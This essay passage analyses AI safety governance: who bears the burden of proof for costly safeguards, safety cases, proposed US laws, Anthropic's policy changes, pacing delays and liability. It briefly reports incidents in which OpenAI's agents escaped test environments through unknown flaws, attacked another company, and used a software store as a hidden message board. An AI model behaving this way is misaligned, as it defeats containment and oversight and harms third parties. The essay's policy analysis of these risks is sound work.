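Suppose a developer has blocked every attack route it knows about and must decide whether to buy a $5 billion safeguard against unknown ones. Neither the developer nor a critic can prove whether an attack nobody has described is coming, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the critic has it, the developer releases the model without the safeguard. If the developer has it, the developer must buy the safeguard or hold the model back.

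### Christiano and Collman

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Joe Collman, argued online about the burden of proof in 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. Christiano accepted that unknown dangers were a valid reason for concern, but he didn't think anyone could shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted. He said that people who want a government or company to do something expensive have to persuade it, and he doubted that many governments or companies would act on the bare claim that something unknown might cause a catastrophe. He liked frameworks because a company's specific commitments give critics something to check, though he would have preferred stricter rules than Anthropic's.

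Collman, who later co-wrote the 2025 critique of company frameworks, replied that a system isn't safe just because its developer has solved every known problem. He compared judging safety that way to testing a model on its training examples, which makes the model look better than it is. He also expected regulators who started with a list of dangers to extend it only when they had concrete evidence of a new one. He thought it would be simpler to include unknown dangers in the rules from the start.

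Christiano and Collman can both point to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company, so an incident prompted a change that general arguments had not. That fits Christiano's view of what persuades people, and it is also the pattern Collman worried about.

But Christiano's argument doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, and legislators sometimes shift it by law. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show the government that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress imposed this requirement after thalidomide injured thousands of babies, mostly abroad.

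Collman also suggested keeping some known problems secret, because he would trust safety measures more if they solved problems their designers hadn't known about. This could help check the weakest figure in the running example, the 30% of the loss that the general safeguard removes. Suppose testers hold back ten known attacks, all equally harmful, and the safeguard stops three. The true share of such attacks it would stop could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which puts the break-even probability between 0.8% and 7.5%. If it stopped 30 out of 100, that range would narrow to about 1.3% to 2.4%. However, somebody would have thought of all these attacks, and the safeguard might do worse against others. Other developers would also remain exposed to the problems while they were kept secret.

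### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma is worse for attack pathways missing from the list of known threats, because a pathway is added once there is good evidence of it. A government that acts only on such evidence will never pay for protection against the unlisted pathways.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks altogether. They point out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They still want policy to follow evidence, so they think the first regulations should make companies produce it.

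California's frontier AI law takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies design their own risk management but must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check what they say. Disclosure and checking probably cost much less than the general safeguard, and they may reveal signs of a danger nobody was looking for.

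But someone has to act on the signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. They treated the release date as enough reason to continue and expected the employees to make the case for stopping.

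How much evidence a government should want depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that blocking a model would lose $20 billion in benefits and that an attack using it would cost $1,000 billion. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, but applying that standard to the attack would make sense only if blocking the model lost $500 billion.

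Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, while blocking a model would lose $20 billion in benefits on average. Wrongly allowing one model would then be far worse than wrongly blocking one, but wrongly blocking models may be much more common. If one model in a hundred would lead to an attack, blocking all hundred would lose $2,000 billion in benefits to prevent a loss of $1,000 billion. Grace reasonably replies that society would probably restart AI development before very long, so many of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. The loss from an attack could also be far larger than $1,000 billion.

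### Safety cases

A developer can accept the burden of proof by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to build or release. A critic ordinarily has to describe an attack, but a safety case requires the developer to argue that no attack is likely enough to matter, and any gap in that argument counts against the developer.

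In the running example, a developer that wanted to show that the total chance of an attack was below 1% could argue as follows:

1. The targeted safeguard reduces the chance of an attack by the listed route from 0.5% to 0.1%.
2. The safeguard is running everywhere it should be.
3. All other routes together add less than 0.9%.

The developer can test the first two claims. The third, an argument from completeness, is the hardest part because no test of a known route supports it.

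A method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many attack routes have been missed. Suppose two teams work separately. One lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%, so its 20 routes are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 25. Together the teams have listed 23 different routes, so about two are missing. But if some routes are hard for anyone to think of, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how likely or harmful the missing routes are.

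A developer doesn't need a complete list of attack pathways if it can show that its model is too weak to help with any serious attack. This was a reasonable argument for early models, but Anthropic can no longer make it convincingly in biology. Another option is to show that the model can't affect anything outside a sealed computer system, but OpenAI's agents got around barriers of that kind by using previously unknown flaws.

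OpenAI, in its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, doubts that these cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in new ways at each level of ability. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, gives the main requirements, which OpenAI was still introducing:

- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
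- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is the best of these for attack pathways that nobody has listed, because it makes someone responsible for looking for what the training team left out. The last rule also helps, since it makes every safety case provisional. But the guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour, so an unknown type could still get through.

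The people who write and judge these reports work for OpenAI. In October it fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the company's working norms and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. That is only their side of the dispute, but a dissent report won't be much use if its author is worried about being fired.

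Reviewers can also approve a safety case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that merely sound coherent. They want the decision-maker to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. An honest record would at least stop a company from presenting the third claim as if it were as well supported as the first two.

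Westover (2026) argues more basically, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to say yes, and Westover expects dangerous work to continue with their approval. He would rather slow AI research now, for instance by banning the use of new models in AI research for their first six months.

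If Westover is right, a strict auditor would block nearly every powerful model and a lenient one would block almost none, so the choice of auditor would matter more than anything in the safety case. A safety case can still expose a missing argument, but a government can't rely on different readers to reach the same answer from it.

### When the US government could step in

Proposals in Washington differ in who has to persuade whom. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

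Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes the Anthropic draft. None of the three bills was law in early December.

| Proposal | Who has to persuade whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer has to persuade a regulator | Put forward in the Senate |
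| Anthropic's draft | The government has to persuade a court | Leaked; Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | The government has to justify blocking a model, with evidence from its own evaluators | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

A very capable model might have no known use in an attack but, by the best available estimate, a 2% chance of causing one by some unlisted route. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could ask the developer why 2% was too high, though the result would depend on how much evidence the regulator required. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, a standard that suits cases where it has discovered a particular plot. In this case it would almost certainly lose, because nobody could describe the catastrophe.

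Evaluators inside a company might learn enough to change the estimate. OpenAI staff knew in June that agents were using a software store as a message board, and an outsider who saw the same alert could have taken it more seriously. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and AI systems can change a lot in that time.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also wants the law to require independent monitors inside every leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, explains why a voluntary arrangement may not be enough. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

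Other legislators have gone straight to proposing that the government be able to shut down or restrict risky models. They unveiled their bill in July after the Hugging Face breach, so it too was a response to an incident (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

Amodei has since asked for more than the leaked draft offered. He wants the government to be able to block releases, and even training, that present an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The risk doesn't have to be imminent, so a regulator could in principle count a 2% chance of an unlisted attack as unacceptable. Amodei also wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable.

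### When only one company pays

Until a law makes every developer buy protection, a careful company may have to pay alone. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, the total chance of an unlisted attack is 2%, and protecting each model costs $1.25 billion, or $5 billion in total.

If the danger is that a model acts on its own, each of the four developers accounts for a quarter of the $20 billion expected loss. A developer that buys the $1.25 billion safeguard reduces the expected loss by $1.5 billion, so the purchase is worthwhile for society even if no other developer follows. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, it saves itself just $150 million. If the danger is instead that a person misuses a model, the attacker can switch to another developer's model, and the safeguard may achieve almost nothing. In either case, the developer may also lose customers to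 rivals that spent the money on better products.

Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026. It had described the old policy as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. The new policy drops that language. As GovAI explains, Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now presents the most demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry, while keeping the protections it already has in place.

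The old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. GovAI prefers the last option, but worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the openness. It also thinks a company that blames competition should do more to get stronger regulation passed.

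Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), cites Anthropic employees who assured outsiders that the conditions for a pause were clear and binding. People relied on those assurances in deciding whether to support the company or work there. He adds that the old exception applied when a rival had taken the risk first or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now go first. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics he quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for making promises it didn't keep.

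Habryka's view seems fair, and the broken promise matters beyond Anthropic. A developer that says it will buy the general safeguard once a model becomes dangerous asks others to accept a promise in place of protection. If they think it has only an even chance of keeping the promise, they should count only half the safeguard's benefit.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic gave up time without waiting for an incident when it delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

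Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, makes forecasts about advanced AI. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Forecasters have estimated the effects of these waits and of a much stronger measure.

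| Measure | Forecast by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days before superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days before superintelligence |
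| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power | Larsen and Dean | About a year before AI starts improving itself explosively |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures aren't an independent check on Lifland's. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call their figure a rough estimate and think even a year would probably not be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost speechless at how little 14 days would achieve.

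Two or three days is a sensible measure of how much time the world gained. It doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's next model will be, because the company has six weeks to improve its security and alignment before it starts training. If it uses that time well, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Other companies' models will be no safer unless those companies do the same.

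When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but points out that a leading company also encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

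Westover argues that a company shows others it is serious by slowing down now, at a real cost, while a promise to stop later is hard to believe. It isn't clear how much the six-week delay cost Anthropic. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors don't mind the delay, it is weak evidence of sacrifice, but competitors also have less excuse not to do the same.

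### Who pays after an attack

Liability could make developers care about losses that would otherwise fall on the public. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself.

Victims of an unlisted attack would find it especially hard to hold the developer liable, because they would have to show that it was careless about something nobody had described. American judges sometimes use a test from a 1947 case, under which a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. This is the same as the break-even rule, so the victims would have to convince a court that the chance of an attack had been above 1.7%, with little better evidence than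 the developer had when it turned down the safeguard.

According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If victims didn't have to prove that the developer was careless, they could recover their losses even when nobody had foreseen the attack. The rule would cover an AI system that attacked someone on its own, but perhaps not a terrorist who used one as intended.

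A company can also pay only what it has. Suppose the developer would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, and the general safeguard would reduce the damage from an attack from $1,000 billion to $700 billion. The developer would pay $100 billion either way, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to buy the safeguard, even though the safeguard would save the public $300 billion.
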